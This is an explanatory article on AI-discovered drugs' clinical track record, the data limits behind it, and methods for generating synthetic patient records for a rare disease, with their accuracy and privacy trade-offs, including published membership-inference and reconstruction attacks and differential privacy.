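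An earlier study by Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in a smaller group: 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules succeeded in Phase 1, but only 4 of 10 in Phase 2. With only ten molecules, the true Phase 2 rate could be from about 17% to 69%. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers the plausible explanation that AI has become good at designing molecules with good drug-like properties but can't yet predict whether a target matters in the disease. The choice of targets could also explain part of the Phase 1 advantage. Roland notes that these programmes most often used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target. Such targets are less likely to cause unexpected problems.

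A higher Phase 1 rate is still worth having. If 75% of programmes passed Phase 1 and the later rates stayed at 28.9%, 57.8% and 90.6%, about 11% would reach the market instead of 7.9%.

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The candidate closest to approval was zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027. Its discoverers used physics simulation as well as machine learning, and people dispute whether it counts as AI-discovered. Other candidates have failed, including Verge Genomics' AI-identified drug for the nerve disease ALS, which didn't get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

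Insilico Medicine developed rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The company used AI both to pick the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design the molecule. Over 12 weeks in the Phase 2a trial (Xu et al., 2025), the 18 patients on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98 millilitres in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, while the 17 on placebo lost an average of 20. This is encouraging, but the groups were so small that the confidence intervals overlapped.

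Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib. 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), a Chinese financial news item about the company's stock-exchange notice, reports that the trial should enrol 320 people at 47 centres in China and compare the drug with placebo for 52 weeks. The main measure is again the change in forced vital capacity. Time until the disease progresses, which matters more directly to patients, is a secondary measure.

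### What money can't buy

A company with a larger budget could run more trials, but researchers may not give people a dose they expect to injure them. In Phase 1, they normally start far below the dose that harmed animals, raise it in steps and stop when side effects become serious. Human data are therefore scarce at the harmful doses needed to model toxicity. Molecules that poison animals are rarely tested in people, so researchers don't learn which of them people would have tolerated.

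Some human data on drug toxicity come from accidents. In 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received an antibody called TGN1412 at one five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed safe in monkeys. All six developed multiple organ failure but survived. The researchers had dosed them minutes apart, and European regulators now expect a trial team to treat one person first and wait before treating others. This precaution is justified, but it slows the collection of human data.

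In later trials, doctors may assign patients at random only while there is real doubt about which treatment is better, and they generally can't give a placebo if going without an existing treatment would cause serious harm. If a drug proves clearly better partway through, the trial may have to stop, and the long-term comparison is lost. Researchers also leave out many pregnant women and test drugs in children late or not at all, so data on these groups are especially scarce.

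A rare disease may have too few patients for a typical trial, even if they all join. If our hospital's disease affects 1 person in 100,000, an average Phase 3 trial of 630 people would need every patient in a population of 63 million. Trials for such diseases are usually much smaller, so their results are less certain.

### Closed, one-sided and inconsistent data

Companies own much of the chemical data that exist. A company that publishes which molecules block an enzyme shows competitors what it is working on and may lose the chance to patent them. Schuhmacher and colleagues noticed the same caution in the US trial registry, where companies often disclose only the minimum about Phase 1 trials. US law generally requires sponsors to post the results of later trials within a year of completion, but it exempts Phase 1. When DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due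 to report, 41% had posted results on time and 64% had posted them at all.

Failed results are especially likely to stay private, even though others could learn from them. *AI in Drug Discovery* recounts how Exscientia, an AI drug company, stopped work on a drug that blocks the adenosine A2A receptor after a competitor's data suggested that the approach had little effect. Without those data, Exscientia might have spent years and a lot of money reaching the same conclusion.

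Unpublished laboratory failures distort what a model learns. Suppose a chemist screens 100,000 molecules, finds 300 that block an enzyme and publishes the best 50. A model that called every molecule active would be right about all 50 published molecules but only 0.3% of the 100,000 screened. A generator fitted to the 50 wouldn't help, because they include no inactive molecules. PubChem, a US government database, is less one-sided because it includes many inactive molecules from publicly funded screens, but these cover only some targets.

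Published measurements also disagree with one another. *Gaps between medical biology and AI drug discovery* (Yin, Fu and Wang, 2025) gives an example from two assays of the A2A receptor in ChEMBL. One measured how well molecules displaced a radioactive tracer from the receptor in pieces of cell membrane. The other measured whether molecules kept human white blood cells from activating, which depends on much else in the cell besides binding. ChEMBL lists both results as a Ki, normally a measure of binding affinity, so a model trained on the combined data would treat them as the same quantity.

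Landrum and Riniker (2024) measured how common such conflicts are by comparing pairs of ChEMBL assays that had tested the same molecules on the same target and reported an IC50, the concentration that halves the target's activity. With light filtering, 27% of the paired values differed by more than tenfold. Closely matching the recorded assay conditions reduced this to 13% but left much less data. A chemist can easily spend months improving a molecule's potency tenfold, so errors of that size can hide the differences a model is supposed to learn. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) quotes the chemist and blogger Derek Lowe, who doubts that anyone knows how to clean up the data.

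### Training together without sharing

Federated learning lets several companies train one model while each keeps its own data. The largest test so far was MELLODDY, a partly EU-funded project that ran from 2019 to 2022 with ten drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and Novartis.

Each company trained a copy of the same neural network on its own assays. The network had a shared part, which converted a chemical structure into a list of numbers, and a private part, which converted those numbers into predictions for that company's assays. After each round of training, the companies masked their proposed changes to the shared part and sent them to a central server, which could compute the total but couldn't read any one company's contribution. The server then sent back the updated shared part for the next round. Because each company kept its own private part, nobody had to decide whether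 two companies' assays measured the same thing.

Heyndrickx, Mervin and colleagues (2023) report that the project drew on more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million molecules, more than a hundred times as many measurements as in ChEMBL. All ten companies got better models than they had built alone, but the gains were modest. The project announced an improvement of about 4% in sorting active from inactive molecules, and a 10% increase in the models' ability to make confident predictions about new types of molecule. Adding more data kept improving the models, but each increase helped less. The largest gains were in predicting safety and how the body handles a drug. Public data on these properties are scarce, so pooling seems most useful where a single company has too few measurements of its own.

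The AI Structural Biology consortium applies the same idea to 3D structures of proteins bound to drug-like molecules, which are scarce in public databases. AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson were early members, and Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined in 2025. Members use software from Apheris to jointly refine OpenFold3, an openly available model that predicts such structures, while each company's structures stay on its own systems. A structure takes far more work to obtain than an assay result, so each one that another company contributes may be worth more.

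Pooling data would help less with clinical results. If the 18 companies that Schuhmacher's team studied jointly trained a model on everything they had tested in people over 17 years, it would learn from about 2,100 active ingredients, compared with MELLODDY's 21 million molecules.

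## How synthetic patient records are made

Pooling data with other institutions would still leave our hospital short of patients, so it may decide to generate synthetic records. The choice of method matters more for our hospital than for one with 60,000 patients, because a method that works well on a large dataset can fail on a small one.

### Simulators that follow written rules

The best-known patient simulator is Synthea, an open-source program from the MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit. In *PySynthea*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) explain how it works and rebuild it in Python. The program first draws an artificial person's age, sex, race and home from census data. It then runs them through disease modules, which are flowcharts of events such as a first symptom, a doctor's visit, a prescription or a death. At each time step, the program checks which arrows the person could follow, picks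 one at random according to set probabilities, and adds any medical event to the record. This continues until the person dies or the simulation ends.

In a simple module for ear infections, a child's chance of infection depends on age. An infection leads to a visit, and the visit may lead to an antibiotic or a painkiller.

Synthea uses no real patients' records, so it cannot leak them. But its output contains only what people have written into its modules. Chen, Chun and colleagues (2019) tested the results in *The validity of synthetic clinical data*, using 1.2 million synthetic residents of Massachusetts. The population's age and sex were about right, but none of the synthetic patients had a complication after a hip or knee replacement, compared with 2.9% of real ones in the state. None with high blood pressure got it under control, compared with about 75% of real patients. The modules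 mostly followed clinical guidelines, which describe how care should go. Synthea had 38 modules then and has many more now, so these particular faults may be gone.

Synthea's records can still be too tidy. *Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints* (Bazgir, Nasir and colleagues, 2026) compared a test dataset built from Synthea patients with real records. Race was unknown for 65% of people in the real records and language for 64%, while the synthetic records had far fewer gaps. Some of the tidiness may have arisen because staff acted out cases with the synthetic patients in a demonstration system.

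SYNRARE, a 2026 extension of Synthea, simulates rare diseases by altering common ones. A user picks an existing module and shifts its probability distributions (Truong and Röttger, 2026). A test result that ranged from 25 to 50 might then range from 50 to 75, though Truong and Röttger recommend much smaller shifts. As an example, they turned bronchitis into an invented rare lung disease that was hard to distinguish from the original. Researchers can use such data to find out how different two diseases must be before an algorithm can separate them. Since the user sets the difference, researchers can't learn about any real disease from the data, and Truong and Röttger recommend using them only for technical testing. Our hospital could therefore use SYNRARE to debug its diagnostic software, but not to train it.

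Rules can also come from reference databases. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) describes 34,666 artificial cases that the model's developers assembled from published lists of each rare disease's symptoms. They mixed in unrelated symptoms at random, because real patients have those too. The lists add knowledge that no single hospital has, but they don't show which symptoms tend to occur in the same patient. Al-Dhamari and colleagues similarly left some links between variables out of their simulation, such as the one between race and state of residence.

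### Drawing one column at a time

Sequential synthesis learns from real records and fills in a synthetic record one column at a time. It uses a basic rule of probability, which for four columns is:

$$p(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4)=p(x_1)\,p(x_2\mid x_1)\,p(x_3\mid x_1,x_2)\,p(x_4\mid x_1,x_2,x_3)$$

The vertical bar means "given". Let $x_1$ be a patient's age group, $x_2$ sex, $x_3$ a diagnosis of heart damage and $x_4$ the outcome, here whether the patient was admitted to hospital within a year. Suppose our hospital's 60 patients divide up like this:

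| Age group | Sex | Patients | With heart damage | With heart damage and admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | Women | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Under 40 | Men | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| 40 and over | Women | 18 | 15 | 6 |
| 40 and over | Men | 12 | 9 | 2 |

For every column after the first, the program fits a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions that sorts patients into groups with similar values in that column. It then builds a synthetic patient as follows:

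1. Draw an age group. Each has a 50% chance, and the draw gives 40 and over.
2. Draw a sex from the older patients, of whom 18 out of 30, or 60%, are women. The draw gives a woman.
3. Draw a diagnosis. Heart damage affects 83% of the older women and 75% of the older men. So small a difference could easily be chance, so the tree keeps the sexes together and uses 24 out of 30, or 80%. The draw gives heart damage.
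4. Draw an outcome. The tree again keeps the sexes together, so the chance of admission is 8 out of 24, or 33%.

The chance of generating an older woman with heart damage who was admitted is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.33, or 8%. In the source data it is 6 out of 60, or 10%. If the trees had kept every subgroup separate, the two figures would match exactly, but the generator could then produce only combinations that already exist among the 60 patients. Merging subgroups allows new combinations. For example, no man under 40 with heart damage was admitted in the source data, but a synthetic one could be if the tree groups men and women of that age together. This generator also keeps the link between age and heart damage, unlike the crude one that drew each column separately.

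For numerical columns, such as blood test results, the program can draw a value from the real patients in the same group. In *An evaluation of the replicability of analyses using synthetic health data*, El Emam, Mosquera and colleagues (2024) smoothed these values so that the output didn't simply repeat real measurements.

Small datasets limit how finely a tree can divide patients. If each group must contain at least five, a tree can sort 60 patients into at most 12 groups, which is too few to capture how a column depends on many others. Allowing smaller groups preserves more of the relationships between columns but makes the synthetic records closer to copies of real ones.

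The order of the columns can matter in practice because each tree is only an approximation, though in theory it shouldn't. *Releasing synthetic data from the Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children* reports that the synthetic data sometimes preserved relationships better when the outcome and its suspected cause came last. Other published advice is to put the most important variables first, so several orders are worth trying.

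### Bayesian networks and copulas

A Bayesian network also draws columns in sequence, but each column depends directly on only a few others, called its parents:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_d)=\prod_{j=1}^{d}p(x_j\mid \text{parents of }x_j)$$

Limiting how many parents each column can have greatly reduces the number of probabilities the generator has to estimate. Ten yes/no columns have 1,024 possible combinations, so describing them fully takes 1,023 probabilities. If no column has more than two parents, 35 are enough.

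In a Bayesian network, each column of the patient data has arrows from its parents, the columns its probabilities depend on. A search program usually chooses the parents. *Augmenting Insufficiently Accruing Oncology Clinical Trials Using Generative Models* (2025) describes a version that starts with a random network and keeps making small changes that improve the fit. It then estimates the probabilities, generates values for the columns without parents, and follows the arrows to generate the rest. Such a search can miss a pair of gene variants that affect a disease only in combination, because adding an arrow from either variant alone doesn't improve the fit. With 60 patients, it can also add arrows that reflect chance.

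Finetti, Roncaglia and colleagues (2025) reviewed 118 rare-disease studies in *Data Augmentation and Synthetic Data Generation in Rare Disease Research*. They judge these explicit models easier to interpret and more reliable on small datasets than neural networks, but say the models reproduce less of the variety among patients. A doctor can check the arrows and object to any that make no medical sense, which is useful when there are too few patients in the data to expose the mistake.

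Another option for small datasets is a copula, which models the spread of each column separately from the links between columns. The program converts every value to its rank within its column, scaled from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). It then fits a fairly simple formula for how the ranks move together, draws new ranks from the formula and converts them back into ages, blood pressures and so on. Faul, Spycher and colleagues applied this method to data from 359 women in Bern in *Copula-Based Synthetic Data Generation* (2026). They argue that simple models are less likely than complex ones to memorise individual patients, but a simple formula can also miss irregular relationships.

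### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a synthetic record $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes a record $x$ and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates between the two and follows this objective:

$$\min_G\max_D\; E_{x}[\log D(x)]+E_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

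$E_x$ is an average over real records and $E_z$ is an average over random inputs. The total is high when the discriminator gives real records a probability near 1 and synthetic ones a probability near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the total and the generator to lower it. If the synthetic records matched the real distribution exactly, the best possible discriminator would output one half for every record.

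Medical tables are hard for a basic GAN to imitate because a blood test's values may cluster around two or three levels and some diagnoses are very rare. CTGAN, the most widely used version for tables, rescales each number relative to its cluster. It also feeds chosen categories to the generator during training so that rare ones appear often enough for it to learn them.

A common failure of GANs is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of record. Suppose 45 of our hospital's patients have a mild form of the disease and 15 a severe form. A basic discriminator scores one record at a time, so it can't detect that the generator is producing only mild patients if each one is convincing. Once it learns to score mild records as probably fake, the generator may switch to severe ones, and the cycle can repeat. *Generative AI-Based Monte Carlo Simulation for Method Evaluation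 Using Synthetic Multilevel Data* (2026) credits CTGAN and similar designs with reducing the problem. But the review *Synthetic data generation methods for longitudinal and time series health data* lists mode collapse among the weaknesses of GANs.

Small datasets can also lead a GAN to copy real records. The CTGAN in *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings* has two hidden layers of 256 units in each network. The connections between those layers alone have 65,536 adjustable weights, or more than 1,000 for each of our hospital's patients. A discriminator that large can memorise all 60 records and reject everything else, which pushes the generator towards copying them.

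El Emam's team compared CTGAN with sequential trees on samples of about 900 to 2,600 people, and the trees reproduced the results of statistical analyses considerably better. One of the paper's listed affiliations is Replica Analytics, a synthetic-data company, so independent confirmation would be welcome. But trees would plausibly do better on samples this small, since they have much less to estimate.

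### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder compresses records and learns to rebuild them. One neural network, the encoder, might reduce a record of 50 columns to five numbers. Instead of exact values, it gives a mean and a spread for each number. A second network, the decoder, draws five numbers from those ranges and tries to reconstruct the original record. Training minimises this loss:

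$$-E_{q(z\mid x)}[\log p(x\mid z)]+KL(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,N(0,I))$$

Here $q(z\mid x)$ is the range of compressed numbers that the encoder assigns to record $x$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises ranges that are far from a standard bell curve, $N(0,I)$, which keeps the compressed records close together. After training, the program can therefore drop the encoder, draw five numbers from the bell curve and decode them into a new patient record.

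Autoencoders are usually easier to train than GANs and less prone to mode collapse, but they tend to produce patients who are too typical. An unusual patient adds little to the total loss, so the networks can reconstruct that patient badly and still keep the loss low. With only 60 real patients, many draws will also land far from any of them, where the decoder had no training examples. It will still output a complete record, and nothing in that record will show that it is unreliable.

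### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the program takes a real record $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over many steps, until only noise is left. Suppose a patient's blood test result is 1.5, after rescaling so that the average is 0, and the random noise is −0.5. At the step where $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64, the noisy value is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.9. A neural network is trained to predict the −0.5 from the 0.9, the other noisy columns and the step number. To make a new patient record, the program starts with pure noise and uses the network to remove it a little at a time.

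Adding numerical noise makes no sense for a categorical column such as sex, so diffusion models for tables often switch some categories at random and train the network to restore them. Training is generally steadier than for a GAN because there is no second network to compete against. But a network that minimised its error perfectly on 60 records would only reproduce those 60. It generates new patients because its fit is imperfect, and on a small dataset it may be hard to train the network enough without it memorising the records.

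Images have far more values than patient tables. A 512-by-512-pixel colour image contains 786,432 numbers, so many systems first compress it with an autoencoder and run the diffusion on the compressed version. Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, does this and lets the user steer the result with a text description. *One-shot synthesis of rare gastrointestinal lesions improves diagnostic accuracy and clinical training* (2025) describes a system built on Stable Diffusion that makes many images of a rare gut lesion from one real image and a separate set of clinical images. One image can't show how the lesion differs between patients, so the variety must come from the other clinical images or from Stable Diffusion's earlier training.

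### Language models that write clinical notes

Large language models can generate tables if each row is written out as text, but they sometimes invent facts or break the format. They are more useful for clinical notes, which the other generators handle poorly.

A patient's notes have to agree with one another over a whole hospital stay. Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues (2026), in *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models*, describe how a team at NHS England tackled this by settling the facts before writing any notes:

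1. A British version of Synthea supplies the patient's age, sex and address, and the language model adds details such as next of kin.
2. The program picks a reason for admission from a hand-made list, and the model fills in the ward, medication and medical history.
3. The model writes a timeline of events, such as ward rounds and operations. A further prompt has the model check whether the timeline is realistic and rewrite parts that aren't.
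4. The model adds staff and details to each event, then writes one note per event, using the patient's information and the events so far.
5. Another check compares each note with the event it describes. To vary the style, the program can assign each member of staff a way of writing, such as bullet points or terse abbreviations.

The released dataset contains about 20 to 50 notes for each of 70 patients, 20 of whom are children. Clinicians helped design the prompts but haven't reviewed this version of the notes.

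The team mostly used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which at first gave almost every patient a penicillin allergy. The program now draws allergies at their national rates and passes the result to the model. On long timelines the model sometimes stopped early and offered to continue, so the team added a prompt that detects unfinished timelines. Both repairs depended on somebody noticing the fault, but a check by the same model may well miss errors it tends to make, and few reviewers would notice a wrong detail about a disease they had never seen.

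This pipeline needs no real patient records, which makes it attractive for testing software. For our hospital's disease, though, the model could draw only on whatever its training text included.

### Asking for rare cases

If our hospital fitted a generator to all its records, and one patient in 1,000 had the disease, about one synthetic patient in 1,000 would have it. To get more, the hospital can condition the generator on the diagnosis, so that it draws from $p(x\mid \text{disease})$ instead of $p(x)$. It could then generate 10,000 synthetic patients with the disease within a day. In sequential synthesis, conditioning means putting the diagnosis first and fixing it at "yes". A conditional GAN gives the label to both networks, and a diffusion model can take it as an extra input at every step.

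But all 10,000 would still be based on the same 60 real people. Suppose 12 of them, or 20%, have seizures. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 32%. A faithful generator would give seizures to about 2,000 of the 10,000 synthetic patients, and a standard calculation that treated them as real would put the rate between 19% and 21%, even though the synthetic records add no information about seizures. If another complication affects 2% of people with the disease, there is about a 30% chance that none of the 60 has it, and a generator that relied on them would have no basis for including it.

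Conditioning lets the generator apply patterns learned from other patients to people with the rare disease. For example, a generator trained on all of the hospital's patients can learn how kidney function declines with age from thousands of ordinary records. This helps if the pattern also holds for people with the disease. If the disease damages the kidneys early, the synthetic patients could look healthier than real ones.

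Outside knowledge can add more than relabelling does. *RareGraph-Synth* (2025) combines public databases of diseases, genes, symptoms and drugs into a network of 8.1 million links. Its diffusion model uses these links to set how much noise it adds to each entry in a patient's record, which steers the output towards medically plausible combinations. The approach is sensible for diseases with few recorded patients, but the databases probably also contain the least information about those diseases.

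### Simpler methods to beat

Before training a neural network, our hospital should try resampling with replacement, also called bootstrapping. The program picks one of the 60 patients at random, copies the record, returns the patient to the pool and picks again. After 60 picks, the new dataset contains about 38 different people, some of them several times. Resampling preserves every link between columns, but it creates no new patients and does not protect privacy.

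Plain resampling can do better than more complex generators. In a study of oncology trials that compared four generators, it came second to sequential trees at standing in for missing participants, ahead of a Bayesian network, a GAN and an autoencoder. The researchers relied on their software package's built-in tuning for the last three, so better settings might have changed the order.

SMOTE, short for Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, creates new cases between existing ones. It picks a patient $x_i$ with the rare disease, finds the most similar patients who also have it, chooses one of them, $x_j$, and places a new patient somewhere on the line between the two:

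$$x_{new}=x_i+\lambda(x_j-x_i),\quad 0\le\lambda\le 1$$

If one patient is 30 with an enzyme level of 4 and a similar one is 50 with a level of 8, then $\lambda=0.25$ gives a synthetic patient a quarter of the way between them, aged 35 with a level of 5. A variant called ADASYN makes more synthetic patients where those with the disease are hardest to tell from those without it.

SMOTE needs no training and works with a few dozen cases. But its synthetic values never fall outside the range of the real ones, and it needs a special rule for categories such as blood group, which have no halfway point. It can also produce patients who couldn't exist, for example by interpolating between a mild and a severe case of a disease that has no form in between.

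### What researchers use

Most published studies of synthetic medical images still use GANs, although diffusion models are becoming more common. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 160 studies published from January 2020 to September 2025. Of these, 119 used GANs and 28, mostly from the later years, used diffusion models.

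*Translation readiness of model-based synthetic tabular data in healthcare* (Castagno, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) found that GANs were also the most common method for generating tables in 37 studies, followed by variational autoencoders. Some of these studies started with very few real records. One generated 500 records from 87, and another generated 4,892 from 78 breast cancer patients, or about 63 per patient.

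Rare-disease researchers more often use simpler methods. In Finetti's review, most of the data were images, and rotating, flipping or recolouring real images made up 49% of the methods. Neural generators accounted for 26%, and SMOTE and other forms of resampling for 10%. The review left out studies in which the technique failed, so it can't show how often these methods work.

Older generators for tables are still in use. *Breaking the Barrier of Hard Samples* (2026) used CTGAN, a variational autoencoder, a Bayesian network and a normalising flow, which converts random numbers into records through a series of reversible steps.

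A newer approach is to train one large model on many different tables, then show it a few rows from a new table and have it produce more. *TabGift* (2026) lists several such models but notes that researchers have explored them much less for generating data than for making predictions. These models suit a hospital with 60 patients because they need little or no further training. However, many learn from artificial tables, which can teach a model how columns generally relate but nothing about a particular metabolic disease.

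## Sharing synthetic records in place of real ones: accuracy against privacy

Suppose our hospital has fitted a generator to its 60 records and is about to send the university a synthetic table. Kulynych and colleagues call the two requirements for such a table validity and privacy. Validity means, as before, that $f(\tilde{S}) \approx f(S)$ for every analysis $f$ the university may run. They define privacy as:

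$$A(G(S\setminus\{x\}))\approx A(G(S\cup\{x\}))$$

A synthetic table counts as private if any attack that someone might realistically run on it gives much the same result whether or not a particular patient's record was in the real table used to fit the generator. An attacker could still conclude that a 70-year-old with the disease probably has heart damage, because 80% of the hospital's older patients do. This isn't a breach under this definition, since the attacker would have reached the same conclusion without that person's record.

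### How accurate counts give patients away

No generator can guarantee both accuracy and privacy for a wide range of analyses, though either is easy to achieve alone. The computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim laid the basis for this result in 2003, when they showed how an attacker can reconstruct individual records from statistics.

Take a clinic with four patients. An attacker knows everything in this table except the last column:

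| Patient | Age | Sex | Smoker | Diabetes | Heart damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Under 40 | Woman | No | No | Yes |
| Ben | 40 and over | Man | No | No | No |
| Carla | 40 and over | Woman | Yes | No | No |
| Dina | 40 and over | Woman | No | Yes | Yes |

The clinic releases a synthetic table that accurately reproduces how many people in each group have heart damage. The attacker counts them:

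- 40 and over (Ben, Carla, Dina): 1
- Women (Anna, Carla, Dina): 2
- Non-smokers (Anna, Ben, Dina): 2
- No diabetes (Anna, Ben, Carla): 1

No single count reveals anyone's diagnosis. But each patient belongs to exactly three of the four groups, so the counts add up to three times the number of people with heart damage, which must be 6 ÷ 3 = 2. Only one of the two is aged 40 or over, so the other must be Anna. Both are women, which rules out Ben, and both are non-smokers, which rules out Carla. The second patient with heart damage must therefore be Dina. The attacker now has all four diagnoses, even if no synthetic record resembles a real patient.

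Small errors in the counts don't prevent this. Suppose that for every possible group of our hospital's 60 patients, the synthetic table gives the number with heart damage to within 2. The attacker looks for any pattern of diagnoses that fits all these counts to within 2. If the attacker's pattern misses $k$ patients who have heart damage, then for that group the true count is $k$ and the attacker's is 0. The published count is within 2 of both, so $k$ can't be more than 4. By the same argument, the pattern wrongly marks at most 4 patients as having heart damage. The attacker therefore gets at most 8 of the 60 diagnoses wrong.

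Kulynych and colleagues explain that if the answers are accurate enough, an attacker can recover most of the secret values with a number of queries roughly proportional to the number of patients. The attacker doesn't have to check every possible group of 60 people, which would take far too long. Each of the four counts in the example links just two columns, and data holders commonly check these same two-column relationships to show that a synthetic table is good.

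In practice, most generators make errors too large for this argument to apply, and those errors give patients some protection. But they also make the synthetic data invalid, and the university cannot tell which answers are wrong.

### Finding out who was in the data

An attacker may only want to know whether a certain person was among the patients. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, tested a membership inference attack that needs nothing from the hospital except one synthetic table. Suppose the target is a woman whose details the attacker already knows. The attack works like this:

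1. Collect records of similar people from another source.
2. Draw many datasets from these records, each as large as the hospital's. Fit the same type of generator to each one and produce synthetic tables.
3. Do the same again with the woman's record added to each dataset.
4. Reduce every synthetic table to a few summary numbers, such as averages and category counts, and train a classifier to tell the tables made with her record from those made without it.
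5. Apply the classifier to the hospital's table.

The practice generators in steps 2 and 3 are called shadow models. The attack succeeds if the woman's record detectably changes the summary numbers, which is more likely the more unusual she is. If 1,000 patients have an average hospital bill of $10,000, replacing one of them with someone whose bill was $12,000 moves the average by about $2. Someone with a $2 million bill would move it by about $2,000.

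Stadler and colleagues ran the attack on samples of 1,000 hospital records from Texas. They scored each patient's protection from 0 (the synthetic table exposes the patient as fully as the real one would) to 1 (it gives the attacker no advantage). Five randomly chosen patients scored close to 1. They also picked five outliers, with very high charges or an unusually high risk of death. Four of these averaged below 0.8 with every generator tested, and one scored almost 0 with a CTGAN.

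A single rare value can expose someone. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) examined a US census dataset with only one person born in the Netherlands. When they included that person's record in the source data, 92% of the synthetic tables contained someone born there, compared with none when they left it out. A rare diagnosis could expose a patient in the same way. If our hospital released a synthetic version of all its records and one patient had a disease found in nobody else, the disease's appearance in the table would show that the patient had been treated there.

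Patients with rare diseases are easy targets for two further reasons. First, the dataset tends to contain few patients similar to them. *Achilles' Heels* (2023) uses a record's average distance from its closest neighbours to predict which records are most vulnerable. Second, their datasets are small, so each patient makes up a larger share. Each of our hospital's 60 patients supplies 1/60 of the generator's data on the disease, compared with 1/1,000 of the data for each patient in the Texas samples.

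An attacker might struggle to find similar records for step 1 when the disease is rare. Rarity isn't reliable protection, though, because an attack by Guépin and colleagues, cited by Yao and colleagues, doesn't need them. *Safeguarding biomedical AI* (Ay, Topaloglu and Zhang, 2026) still describes the danger to synthetic cancer registries as a possibility, since there are few confirmed cases of attackers identifying patients this way.

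### Why distance from real records doesn't establish privacy

Many companies and researchers measure the distance from each synthetic record to the closest real one instead of running attacks. They assume that a record unlike any patient's can't expose a patient. To decide what counts as too close, they keep some real records out of the generator's source data. The synthetic table passes if it is no closer to the source data than these held-out records are. The comparison usually uses the 5th percentile of these distances, the value below which the closest 5% of records fall. *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data* (2021), which also simulated attacks, used a distance measure of this general kind to put the disclosure risk at 0.0% for three of four medical datasets.

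*The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2023) gives simple examples of tables that pass similarity-based privacy tests but shouldn't. One is an exact copy of the held-out patients, which passes because its distances to the source data are identical to theirs. Another contains near-copies of every outlier in the source data, plus a huge number of identical, very ordinary records that keep the 5th percentile of distances to the source data high enough to pass.

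Ordinary generators cause the same problem even when no one is trying to cheat. Yao and colleagues produced more than 10,000 synthetic tables from census and bank data with three generators, and nearly all passed. They then attacked the tables and scored each attack from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for certainty. For one generator, they attacked all 1,000 people in the source data. The attack scored at least 0.6 against 200 of them and at least 0.8 against 54, although every table had passed. The tables passed because distance treats all columns alike, so one revealing value among 15 barely changes it. For the person born in the Netherlands, the synthetic records with that birthplace weren't the closest to the real record.

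Publishing the distance scores can itself expose real records. Some commercial products let customers generate as many tables as they like and see the scores for each one. An attacker can add a guessed record to a table and check whether the number of exact matches with real records goes up. If it does, the guess is right. By changing guesses one column at a time, Ganev and De Cristofaro recovered between 78% and 100% of the outliers in their datasets. The attack requires repeated access to both the generator and the scores, so it wouldn't work against a single table sent to a university.

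Distance checks remain popular because they need little computing. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) points out that shadow models are impractical for a company with billions of records that change every week. That limit doesn't apply to our hospital, which can fit a small generator to 60 records a thousand times without much computing.

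But a failed attack doesn't prove the table is safe, because a better attack might succeed. A sensible precaution is to try the attack on a table known to leak. *CoRTeC* (2026) does this by presenting 900 real records as synthetic. Three of its four attacks detected the leak on both datasets tested.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what any attack can achieve, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Let $M$ be a program with some randomness in it, such as one that fits a generator and releases a synthetic table. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. The program is differentially private if, for every set $B$ of possible outputs:

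$$P[M(D)\in B]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in B]+\delta$$

$\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stricter privacy. $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular woman is in the real data. If $\delta$ is 0, the synthetic table can raise this to at most 52.5% when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, 73% when $\varepsilon$ is 1, and 99.995% when $\varepsilon$ is 10.

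Real attacks usually fall well short of the limit. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) describes a synthetic release of survey answers and Oura device data with $\varepsilon = 10$. An attack on eight easily identifiable records showed no meaningful risk. This is mildly reassuring, but the attack relied on closest distance, which is a weak test.

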